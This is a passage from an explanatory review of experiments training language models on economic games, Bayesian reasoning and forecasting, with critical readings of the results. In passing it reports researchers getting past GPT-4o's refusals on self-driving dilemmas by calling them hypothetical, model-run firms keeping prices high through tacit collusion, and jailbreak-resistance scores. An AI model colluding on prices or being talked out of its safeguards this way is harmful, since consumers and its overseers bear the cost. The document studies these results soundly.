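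Without the identity cues, the selfish agent returned money in the trust game only 9% of the time, much closer to payoff maximisation than the main version's 55%. Lu and colleagues describe the overall effect of the cues as limited, but their effect on this choice was larger than most of the other effects they report.

### The estimated preferences

To summarise all these choices, Lu and colleagues fitted the utility function that Van Leeuwen and Alger had used for people:

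*u* = (1 − *κ*) × own payoff + *κ* × payoff if the other player did the same − *α* × expected shortfall − *β* × expected lead

The shortfall is how far the agent ends up behind the other player, and the lead is how far it ends up ahead. A high *α* therefore represents envy and a high *β* represents guilt. The agent chooses a strategy with probability proportional to exp(*u*/*λ*), so its choices follow the utility function closely when *λ* is small and are noisier when *λ* is large.

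| | Envy (*α*) | Guilt (*β*) | Kantian concern (*κ*) | Noise (*λ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| Target for selfish agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Selfish agent | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| Target for moral agent | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| Moral agent | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

Suppose a second mover can cooperate, which gives each player 45 points, or defect, which gives the second mover 90 and the other player 10. With a guilt weight of 0.61, guilt subtracts 48.8 points for the 80-point lead, so defecting is worth only 41.2 and the agent cooperates. With the selfish agent's weight of 0.22, defecting is worth 72.4, so the agent defects. This calculation ignores the smaller Kantian term, but it shows how the drop in guilt accounts for the change in behaviour.

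The moral agent's Kantian concern (*κ*) rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to its target of 0.5, though it kept much of GPT-4o's guilt. The selfish agent moved toward its target on guilt but away from it on Kantian concern. Lu and colleagues suggest that *κ* is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does, because the two sums in the utility function are then nearly equal. The dataset may also have been too small or narrow.

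Both trained agents also have a higher noise parameter, *λ*, than GPT-4o, which means that this family of preferences explains their choices less precisely than it explains GPT-4o's. Lu and colleagues still conclude that fine-tuning made the models' decisions more internally consistent, but they didn't measure consistency with a test such as GARP.

Lu and colleagues present the estimates as a summary of behaviour, given how little the answers varied, so they should not be read as hidden values inside the model. The estimates can also change between versions of the analysis. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later article by three of the same researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu), gives GPT-4o a guilt weight of 0.67 and an envy weight of 0.18, which is close to the human level instead of far below it.

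### Did selfish training make GPT-4o less human-like?

People have played the same games, so their choices can be compared with the models'. For the seven choices in the tables above, GPT-4o's average rate before training differed from people's by 43 percentage points. The difference was 38 points for the selfish agent and 47 for the moral agent. It was only 29 for o3-mini, which had not been trained to imitate people or to follow these utility functions.

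Training on selfish choices made GPT-4o slightly more human-like by this crude measure, because it had started out much more generous than people. Its rate of returning money fell from 95% to 55%, compared with 33% for people, and its guilt weight fell almost exactly to the human level. Its acceptance of unequal offers moved away from human behaviour, falling from about the human rate to 35 points below it. The other differences from people changed little, except that its rate of cooperating after the other player cooperated fell from 98% to 0%, which is closer to people's 31%.

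Average rates don't show whether a model responds to incentives as people do. More people cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when cooperation paid better, but the selfish agent gave the same three answers whatever the payoffs. Van Leeuwen and Alger also found that their participants differed considerably and fell into two or three types. People of every type had some Kantian concern, along with a dislike of being ahead, a dislike of being behind, or both. One trained agent with one utility function can't reproduce that variety. Lu and colleagues also tested only the model's own choices, not whether training changed its ability to predict individual people.

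### Dilemmas about self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues tested whether the preferences carried over by using two 2016 studies by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. In these studies, a car can either stay on course and kill a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. GPT-4o often refused to answer such questions, so the researchers told it that the experiment was hypothetical and nobody would be harmed.

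In the first study, with one passenger and ten pedestrians, GPT-4o and both trained agents called swerving the moral choice every time. Between 74% and 79% of people agreed. The agents' identical answers don't show whether they had learned different preferences. Lu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's earlier safety training had already pushed the model toward harm-minimising answers, and they warn that fine-tuning may shift behaviour only within a fairly narrow range.

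The second study had 20 pedestrians, and the passenger was accompanied by a family member or a coworker. It also asked how likely the respondent was to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Car and companion | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
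| Protects passengers, family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

People approved of saving the most lives but preferred to buy a car that would protect them. None of the models showed this pattern. The moral agent gave nearly the same answer for a family member and a coworker, which Lu and colleagues interpret as Kantian impartiality. GPT-4o's answers were also fairly stable before training, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the 400 examples.

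Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish agent's drop from 88 to 20 as sensitivity to personal stakes. But a self-interested buyer should want a car that protects its passengers, and this agent's interest in such a car was close to zero in both cases. Its average of 20 had a standard deviation of 40, as one would expect if it had answered 100 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. When a family member was in the car, it apparently wanted neither kind of car most of the time. A buyer can consistently reject both, but that choice is hard to derive from maximising one's own payoff.

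The tables give little support for Chen, Hansen and Lu's claim that the moral agent matches human moral judgments in these dilemmas more closely than GPT-4o or the selfish agent does. In the second study, people rated the appropriateness of saving the most lives at 60 with a family member and 66 with a coworker. The moral agent's ratings were 94 and 99, GPT-4o's were 96 and nearly 100, and the selfish agent's were both 100. In the first study, GPT-4o's ratings were closer to people's than the moral agent's were.

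### Setting prices against a competitor

The other transfer test was a market with two firms, each run by a model. Every unit costs a firm $1. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm *i* sells

*q*ᵢ = 100 × exp(8 − 4*p*ᵢ) / [exp(8 − 4*p*₁) + exp(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1]

and earns (*p*ᵢ − 1) × *q*ᵢ. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about $1.47 and earn 44.6 between them. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge about $1.93 and earn 67.5. Prices well above $1.47 can therefore be a sign of tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

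Each model set prices for 300 rounds and received its recent results and the notes it had written in earlier rounds. One prompt emphasised long-run profit and warned against anything that would undermine it. The other encouraged experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Lu and colleagues ran each pairing three times and averaged the prices from the last 20 rounds:

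| Pairing | Profit prompt | Competition prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Two selfish agents | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Two moral agents | $1.64 | $1.44 |

Under the profit prompt, GPT-4o's prices were about four fifths of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The selfish agents' prices were a little over half of the way, and the moral agents' a little over a third. When a selfish agent faced a moral one, the selfish agent's price averaged $1.66 and the moral agent's $1.68. The prompt mattered at least as much as the training, since switching prompts changed the selfish agents' average price by 25 cents.

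With the competition prompt, the selfish agents' average price was almost exactly the equilibrium price. But their individual prices were widely scattered around it, so the average doesn't show that they had found the equilibrium. The equilibrium price also isn't the only sensible choice for a selfish firm, because keeping prices high can be in each firm's own interest when the same firms meet for hundreds of rounds.

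The moral agents' low prices are harder to reconcile with *Homo moralis*. Lu and colleagues consider them consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. But the utility function that generated the training data includes only the agent's own payoff. A firm with this utility function considers what it would earn if its competitor charged the same price, which gives it a reason to raise prices, because both firms earn more when both charge above $1.47. With the demand function above and *κ* at 0.5, two such firms would settle at about $1.71 in a single round. The moral agents charged less than that under both prompts. The utility function doesn't predict these low prices, which might come from a general tendency toward fairness that the agents acquired in training, or from something unrelated.

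Three runs per condition is also a very small sample, because successive prices within a run depend on one another. Chen, Hansen and Lu describe somewhat different results, in which GPT-4o sometimes prices above the monopoly level and the selfish agent settles at it. In the 2026 revision, GPT-4o stays below the monopoly price and the selfish agents average about 20 cents less than it.

### Safety benchmarks

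Lu and colleagues also ran a fine-tuned model on standard safety tests to check whether economic training had damaged other behaviour. On StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to extract harmful answers, the model scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, the score rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Factual accuracy on short questions was almost unchanged, at 0.37 compared with 0.36.

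The model also scored 0.97 on BBQ, a test of social bias, both on questions with enough information to answer and on questions where the right answer was "unknown". According to Chen, Hansen and Lu, GPT-4o had scored 0.72 on the questions with enough information. They also say the fine-tuned model was the moral agent, which is unclear in the original paper.

GPT-4o's resistance to harmful prompts nearly quadrupled after training on 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas. It would be remarkable if the games themselves caused this. The experiment can't show which part of the training was responsible, because Lu and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on, say, 400 arithmetic problems with similarly careful reasoning. The StrongREJECT result comes from 100 prompts, and an automated grader scored the answers. The abstract of the January 2026 version highlighted the safety gains, while the February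 abstract omits them, although the results remain in the paper.

Chen, Hansen and Lu say that much work remains before anyone can rely on this kind of transfer. They propose testing a trained model on new payoffs, wordings and simulated institutions in the domain where a company plans to use it, and repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. Neither paper gives separate safety scores for the selfish agent, so it is unknown whether training a model to maximise its own payoff would raise or lower them.

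## Does training on economics problems or ideal reasoning carry over to new decisions?

The GPT-4o agent that Lu and colleagues trained on self-interested choices learned one game well but behaved oddly in others, perhaps because all its training examples came from that game. Other researchers have trained models on economics exam questions, the recommendations of an ideal reasoner and forecasts of real events. Their models generally improved, but how far the improvement carried over to new tasks also matters. Transfer is near when the new task has the same structure as the training task, such as booking a hotel after training on booking flights, and far when the structure differs.

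### Recon's training

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a model called Recon on economics problems. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned to reason in writing by imitating DeepSeek's much larger R1. They first gave six models 50 questions from each of 50 categories, 48 of them from Raman and colleagues' STEER benchmark. They then built a dataset from 15 difficult categories, with more training questions where the models had made more errors. It has 300 test questions and 1,800 training questions:

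| Topic | Training questions |
|---|---|
| Repeated games, such as which punishments sustain cooperation | 650 |
| Sequential games | 250 |
| Equilibria of one-shot games | 250 |
| Ordering economic events, or judging whether one implies another | 250 |
| Behavioural biases, such as the certainty effect | 175 |
| Attitudes to risk in auctions | 150 |
| Voting and risk sharing | 75 |

The sequential games require backward induction, which means working out the last move first. In one question, two investors, Alex and Taylor, negotiate with a company. Alex can settle now for a profit of about 31,700 or pass the decision to Taylor. Taylor can then settle for 47,400 or pass it back, in which case Taylor gets 83,700 and Alex 99,000. Taylor would pass it back, so Alex should not settle in the first round.

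For supervised fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, attempt all 1,800 training questions and kept the 868 solutions that reached the right answer. Recon was therefore not trained on worked solutions to the problems QwQ-32B got wrong. This stage ran for 2,700 steps at a stated eight examples per step, which is about 25 passes through the same solutions.

Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote several answers to each question, and a program gave each one a score:

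- 5 points if it matched the answer key exactly.
- 2 points if only the option number matched.
- −3 points if it was wrong.
- −4 or −5 points if it broke the format or the program couldn't find an answer.

Training then made an answer more or less likely according to

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

where *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. If two of eight answers are right and six are wrong, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation about 3.5. Each right answer then gets an *A* of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers earn the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.

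This scoring method rewards correct answers to textbook problems. It doesn't check whether answers to different questions are consistent, and the model never makes its own choices for a payoff. Zhou and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without the worked solutions, but that training did not fully converge.

### Recon's test scores and games

Besides the 300 test questions, Zhou and colleagues tested the model on two different sets of ten games. In the first set, two copies of the model played each game 20 times, and the researchers measured how often the copies reached a Nash equilibrium. In the second, the model played each game ten times against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table also includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size without special training in reasoning.

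| Test | Qwen2.5 | Recon's starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics questions answered correctly | – | 48% | 60% | 62% |
| Equilibrium reached, simultaneous games | 37% | 39% | 47% | 51% |
| Equilibrium reached, sequential games | 32% | 79% | 78% | 86% |
| Win rate against GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 49% | 53% | 56% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers on the 300 economics questions from 145 to 179, and reinforcement learning raised it to 186. Zhou and colleagues report the last score as 63%, but it is 62%. The gain from supervised fine-tuning is probably real, but the seven-question difference between 179 and 186 could easily be chance.

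It is less clear that the economics content contributed much to the gain. Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on, say, 1,800 physics problems. Some of the improvement could come from extra training in reasoning, or from learning to write the final answer in the format the marking program requires.

Equilibrium play rose from 59% to 68.5% across all ten games, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. But about three quarters of the gain came from two games, Wait-Go and Hot-Cold, and in Trigame the rate fell from 65% to 50%. Even before economics training, the model was far ahead of Qwen2.5, which reached an equilibrium in only 34.5% of games. That gap is more than twice as large as the gain from economics training, so general training in reasoning may matter more for this kind of play.

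Reaching an equilibrium is also an imperfect measure of rationality. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different places, and meeting at either place is an equilibrium. If each player goes to their own favourite place, they reach neither equilibrium, although neither player has acted irrationally.

The results against GPT-4o-mini are weaker. Recon won 56 of 100 games and its starting model won 49, a gap that chance could explain. Both lost all ten games of Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. Zhou and colleagues argue that Nim depends on a mathematical trick and not on incentives, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 won seven of its ten Nim games.

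Zhou and colleagues conclude that Recon learned principles of economic rationality that apply "even to games it never saw during training". The games were new, but Recon had practised the methods for solving them on 250 backward induction problems and 100 problems about finding Nash equilibria. They also highlight its gains in negotiation and in a board game called Breakthrough, which they say require look-ahead and bidding skills that the training data never explicitly included. But the data included 150 questions about bidding in auctions, and the backward induction problem about Alex and Taylor is a negotiation.

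The transfer is therefore fairly near. Recon went from answering multiple-choice questions about strategy to making moves in games that reward the same strategic reasoning. That is still useful, since answering questions well doesn't guarantee good play. A sequential game called Draco provides a little evidence of how Recon did it. After both stages of training, the model drew up the game tree and reasoned backward from the end, whereas after supervised fine-tuning alone it had worked through the payoffs less formally.

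Zhou and colleagues did not compare Recon with people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the starting model reached mutual defection in 19 of 20 games, and two copies of Recon did so every time. People cooperate much more often than Recon does, but economics training caused very little of that difference.

### Imitating an ideal travel agent

An assistant often has to make recommendations with incomplete information, unlike in exam questions, which have a known answer. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models for this situation in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the customer wanted. After five rounds, a good assistant should be able to predict the customer's preferences fairly well.

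The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The simulated customer gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. There are 624 possible customers, one for each combination of weights except all zeros.

The ideal reasoner is a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 customers as equally likely. If the customer picks an expensive direct flight over two cheap ones with stops, the program uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability of customers who would have chosen differently. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility under these updated probabilities.

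Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models in two ways. One version learned from an oracle, an imaginary assistant that always recommends the flight the customer wants, and the other from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Both methods used ten conversations with each of the 624 customers. The training examples contained only the recommended flights and the customer's responses, not the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities.

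After each round, the researchers tested the models on 100 new sets of flights. Before training, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose correctly 37% of the time after both one round and five, only slightly better than guessing. Training with the oracle raised its accuracy after five rounds to 61%, and training with the Bayesian Assistant raised it to 76%. The Bayesian Assistant itself reached 81%.

The Bayesian Assistant's mistakes are better training examples than the oracle's correct answers because its recommendations, like the online grocer's prediction about coffee, are right given the evidence so far. The oracle's early recommendations depend on information the model doesn't have. Qiu and colleagues tested two other possible explanations and ruled them out.

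Three simpler remedies did not produce a meaningful improvement: asking the models to reason step by step, giving them the flight details as plain numbers, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds. Base models did no better, so post-training alone does not explain the original weakness.

The model's use of evidence improved. This is related to coherence, since Bayes' rule describes how probabilities should change to stay consistent with one another. But the Bayesian Assistant is a stricter standard than coherence, because it also has the right assumptions about how customers choose. The training does not involve maximising the model's own payoff, since the utility in the calculation is the customer's.

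### From flights to hotels and shopping

Qiu and colleagues then tested the models on two tasks outside the training data. The first was recommending hotels, which differed in distance, price, rating and amenities. The second was recommending real products from a simulated online shop, where a customer might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. These are the percentages of correct recommendations after the final round:

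| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, oracle | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B, oracle | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, oracle | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian | 68 | 59 | 69 |

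The hotel task tests near transfer, because it has the same structure as the flight task with different labels. The shopping task differs more from the flight task. Its products have long written descriptions instead of four numbers, and the range of possible tastes is so large that it would be hard to write a Bayesian Assistant for it. The shopping result is therefore the strongest evidence so far that training on an artificial problem can improve decisions in a more realistic one.

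The Bayesian models still did worse at shopping than models trained directly on shopping data. For Qwen, the oracle version was only three points behind the Bayesian one, so most of the Bayesian version's gain may have come from practice at learning a customer's tastes over several rounds, regardless of the teacher. All these tasks involve inferring what a customer likes from a series of choices, so they don't show whether the same training would improve a medical diagnosis or a choice between gambles.

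Qiu and colleagues also had people take the assistant's role with 48 of the simulated customers. The people's accuracy rose from 39% after one round to 47% after five. Training took Gemma from 10 points below people to 29 points above them, which is too far above to be human-like. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model's errors resemble human errors. Qiu and colleagues say they did not aim to replicate human behaviour.

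In a further test, 500 people acted as customers. They stated their preferences and then chose flights, and their choices didn't always match what they had said. The original models did well from the first round, apparently because many people want similar things, such as a low price, but only the trained models improved as they saw more choices. The Bayesian versions even did better than the Bayesian Assistant, which expects customers to follow their preferences exactly.

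### Do the trained models hold Bayesian beliefs?

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without doing a similar calculation. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Qiu and colleagues' models to see whether this was happening. Their main results are for Gemma, whose Bayesian version agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle version.

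When the Bayesian version disagreed with the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice. On average, it gave that flight a probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%. The oracle version's errors matched the program's ranking less closely, with averages of 48% for the second choice and 26% for the last.

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs using probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. For each flight feature, a probe estimated the probabilities the model gave to the five possible weights. In both trained versions, the probes recovered something close to the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs from the middle layers. The match was better in the Bayesian version, and the original model showed almost no sign of such beliefs.

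A belief that can be read from the model's internal activity might still have no effect on its recommendation. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of that activity with a pattern typical of a customer who, for example, strongly prefers low prices. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should under the new belief and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian version responded correctly 77% of the time and the oracle version 52%, where chance is 50%.

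The researchers also replaced the model's final step with a program that used the beliefs from the probes to calculate which flight had the highest expected utility. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose 2 points to 86% for the Bayesian version and 9 points to 78% for the oracle version. The oracle version evidently contained information about the customer that it wasn't using, while the Bayesian version used nearly all the information the probes could recover.

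These results suggest, but don't prove, that the model learned a procedure and not just a set of answers. Overwriting the activity at a single point had no effect, so the researchers had to overwrite it across eight layers and dozens of tokens at once. Probes can also miss information or decode it incorrectly. The analysis covers only the flight task, so it doesn't show whether the same internal beliefs explain the gains in shopping.

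The choice of teacher matters in this kind of training. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports another attempt to train language models on a Bayesian agent's behaviour, and includes a comparison in which the teacher was a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B. This teacher succeeded in only 0.2% of its training episodes on a task that involved identifying a hidden circuit, and in 7.8% on a task about films. Yet the models trained on its behaviour had the lowest prediction error of all the students on held-out examples. A teacher that keeps making the same move is easy to imitate, so low prediction error doesn't show that a dataset contains good judgement.

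Models without this training still have trouble updating and using beliefs. In *BayesBench* (2026), smaller models adjusted too little to new evidence, while larger ones could move too far toward extreme probabilities when the evidence was lopsided. In a task with a sequence of 50 film ratings by one user, models could often infer something about the user's tastes but did not reliably use it to predict the user's rating of a film outside the sequence.

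### Training for coherent probabilities

Some researchers have tried to make a model's probabilities more consistent without using an ideal reasoner. Andrews cites early work by Betz and Richardson (2023), who found that self-training made the probabilities of language models trained on synthetic data more coherent.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied whether a model's probabilities stay stable when it has learned nothing new. They asked Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice question and had it write one answer after another in the same session. Its earlier answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

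E[*θ*ₙ₊ₖ | first *n* answers] = *θ*ₙ

Here *θ*ₙ is the model's set of probabilities after *n* answers, and E is the average over the answers it might write next. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60%. If writing A would raise this to 70% and writing B would lower it to 45%, the average is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%, which satisfies the condition. If writing B would instead leave it at 60%, the average is 66%, which violates the condition because the probability of A would predictably rise for no good reason.

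On commonsense questions, the model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the session with five answers that the model had given separately removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a self-consistency loss, which penalizes drift, so that they would give stable probabilities from the start. They report that their methods greatly reduced drift without reducing accuracy.

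The penalty improves only one kind of coherence. A model could satisfy the martingale property while giving rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, a violation that the Dutch-book penalty would count. A model that is always certain of the same answer also satisfies the property, so the accuracy result matters. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on multiple-choice benchmarks, so the transfer is near. Correct answers to those questions also don't measure human-likeness.

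Coherence can also improve even when it isn't the goal of training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast events. According to Andrews, this training reduced the model's arbitrage violations on a benchmark by Paleka and colleagues, which compares forecasts of logically related events. An arbitrage violation is a contradiction that someone could exploit for a guaranteed gain, as in a Dutch book.

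Rewarding a model for forecasts with low squared error pushes it toward coherent probabilities, even if each answer is scored separately. This common score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain, the probabilities add up to more than 1 and the score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever the weather. Giving 0.5 to both scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is better in either case. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens.

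Training carried over further here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, since practice at saying what will happen made forecasts across linked questions more consistent, but both tasks were still forecasting. Neither result shows that a model with more coherent probabilities makes better decisions.

### Good probabilities and bad investments

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found a gap between the probabilities models estimated and the decisions they made. In each of six rounds, a model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock paid $10 three quarters of the time, and a bad one a quarter of the time. After every round, the model saw the stock's result, whichever asset it had chosen, and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

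A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so if the stock is good with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 5. A payoff maximiser should buy it only when this exceeds the bond's $3, which requires *p* to be above 0.8. If the odds start even, one $10 payment raises *p* to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.9, so the stock becomes the better choice only after the second payment.

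Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and asked what experiences it brought to mind. Zheng told the model that the picture was unrelated to the investment. Across eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, cheerful pictures raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points compared with gloomy ones. The models' probability estimates hardly changed and stayed close to the correct Bayesian values. If the models had acted on their own estimates, they would have earned significantly more.

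Telling the models to base their decisions on their latest estimates did not remove the effect. The GPT-5 models were less susceptible, so the effect may shrink further as models improve. Zheng shows that the models stated accurate probabilities, but this doesn't establish that they "know" the right choice, because they may not know that 0.8 is the threshold for buying the stock. When the probability question came immediately after the picture, the picture affected the estimates too.

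The fine-tuning experiment in this paper did not try to teach models the decision rule. Instead, Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on text with a positive or negative tone. Two copies learned from several thousand invented financial news stories each, and two from invented restaurant reviews. None of this text explained how to choose between a stock and a bond, but it changed how often the models bought the stock:

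| Training text | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 59% | 34% |
| Restaurant reviews | 51% | 42% |

The effect of the restaurant reviews is far transfer, but the models did not become more rational in any sense. The reviews contained no information about the stock, so they gave the models no reason to take more or less risk. Zheng notes that in earlier research on people, the effects of experience were specific to a domain. This suggests that the models were less human-like in this respect, although they and the people did not take the same test.

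The training also affected a more practical task, in which the models rated real news headlines about companies as good, bad or uncertain on a scale from 1 to −1. The copy trained on positive financial news gave an average score of 0.20, and the copy trained on negative news gave −0.41. Trading on the positive copy's scores produced substantially worse returns.

Zheng's results don't show whether training on the correct rule would close the gap between probabilities and choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues' findings are more encouraging, since the model that imitated good decisions made nearly full use of the beliefs the probes could find. But Zheng's experiment shows that a model can learn from the tone of its training text. If most of the gambles in a dataset of economic judgements happened to pay off, for example, a model might learn to take more risks as well as to calculate expected values.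 A developer could check for this by training a second copy on the same problems with the tone of the stories reversed.

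## Does training toward correct and approved answers make models less human-like?

Ordinary post-training usually makes a language model worse at predicting what people will do. Two large comparisons from 2026 found this by testing models before and after post-training. The effect reverses in some simple tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries, and post-training gave some older models human biases they hadn't shown before. But the developers of all these models were aiming for helpful and correct answers, not economically coherent choices.

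### Predicting people in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- Bargaining: two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which can lose value with each round. The person accepts or rejects the other player's offers.
- Persuasion: over 20 rounds, a seller describes products that may be good or bad, and the person decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale.
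- Negotiation: a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. The person can accept, reject or trade with someone else for no gain.
- Repeated matrix games: the person plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Battle of the Sexes.

The opponents were language models, though the participants did not know this for certain. A pair of models counted for a game only if both gave at least 80% of their probability to the permitted answers, and at least one had a correlation of 0.3 or more with people's decisions. Of 480 possible comparisons, 235 qualified:

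| Game | Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The filters removed more than half of the comparisons, but base models also led without them, by 380 to 100. Some of the gaps were large. In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's decisions, compared with −0.36 for the post-trained version, which tended to give a higher probability of acceptance to the offers that people rejected. Larger models also showed larger gaps. The median advantage of base models in bargaining was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

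Shapira and colleagues' significance test overstates the certainty of this result. It gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that such a lopsided result would arise by chance, but it treats the comparisons as independent coin flips. They are not independent, because all the models predicted the same decisions and 32 of the 120 pairs belong to one family, Qwen. Still, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

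Prompt format probably did not cause the difference, which persisted when base and post-trained models received the same format. Post-trained models normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks who wrote each message, while base models receive plain text. When both received plain text, base models won five times as often as post-trained ones. When both received the chat template, which the base models had never seen in training, the ratio was 5.3 to 1.

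Shapira and colleagues also tried 14 versions of the prompt in bargaining and negotiation, ten of which produced enough usable answers. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 to 3 when the prompt explicitly asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, so the post-trained models were not simply mistaking the task for a request to decide for themselves. Describing the player as selfish, fair-minded or emotional made little difference; with the selfish description, for example, base models won 100 to 6.

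Base models need a prompt that makes an answer almost the only plausible continuation. The successful prompts ended in the middle of a structured record, just before the word for the decision. Some other prompts ended more loosely, and base models then assigned less than 10% of their probability to the permitted answers.

### First rounds, one-shot games and lotteries

Post-trained models did better when there was no history of play to consider:

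| Task | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Among the first-round results, only the one for bargaining is statistically significant. The others are close enough to even that chance could explain them.

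Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal in one-shot games. These games are common in models' training text, so post-training may reinforce the textbook answers. People may also behave more as theory predicts when they have no reputation to protect and no earlier slight to punish. For lotteries, they suggest post-training helps because predicting the choice depends on understanding how the decision is structured and following instructions.

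To test the connection with theory, the researchers calculated a Nash equilibrium for each one-shot game. A third of the games have several equilibria in which each player picks one move with certainty. For these, they used the mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. Suppose two people each get 2 points for meeting at their own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's and nothing for missing each other. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite two thirds of the time.

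The equilibrium probabilities correlated at 0.62 with the choices people made, so theory predicted behaviour in these games reasonably well. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. The post-trained version was closer to equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs.

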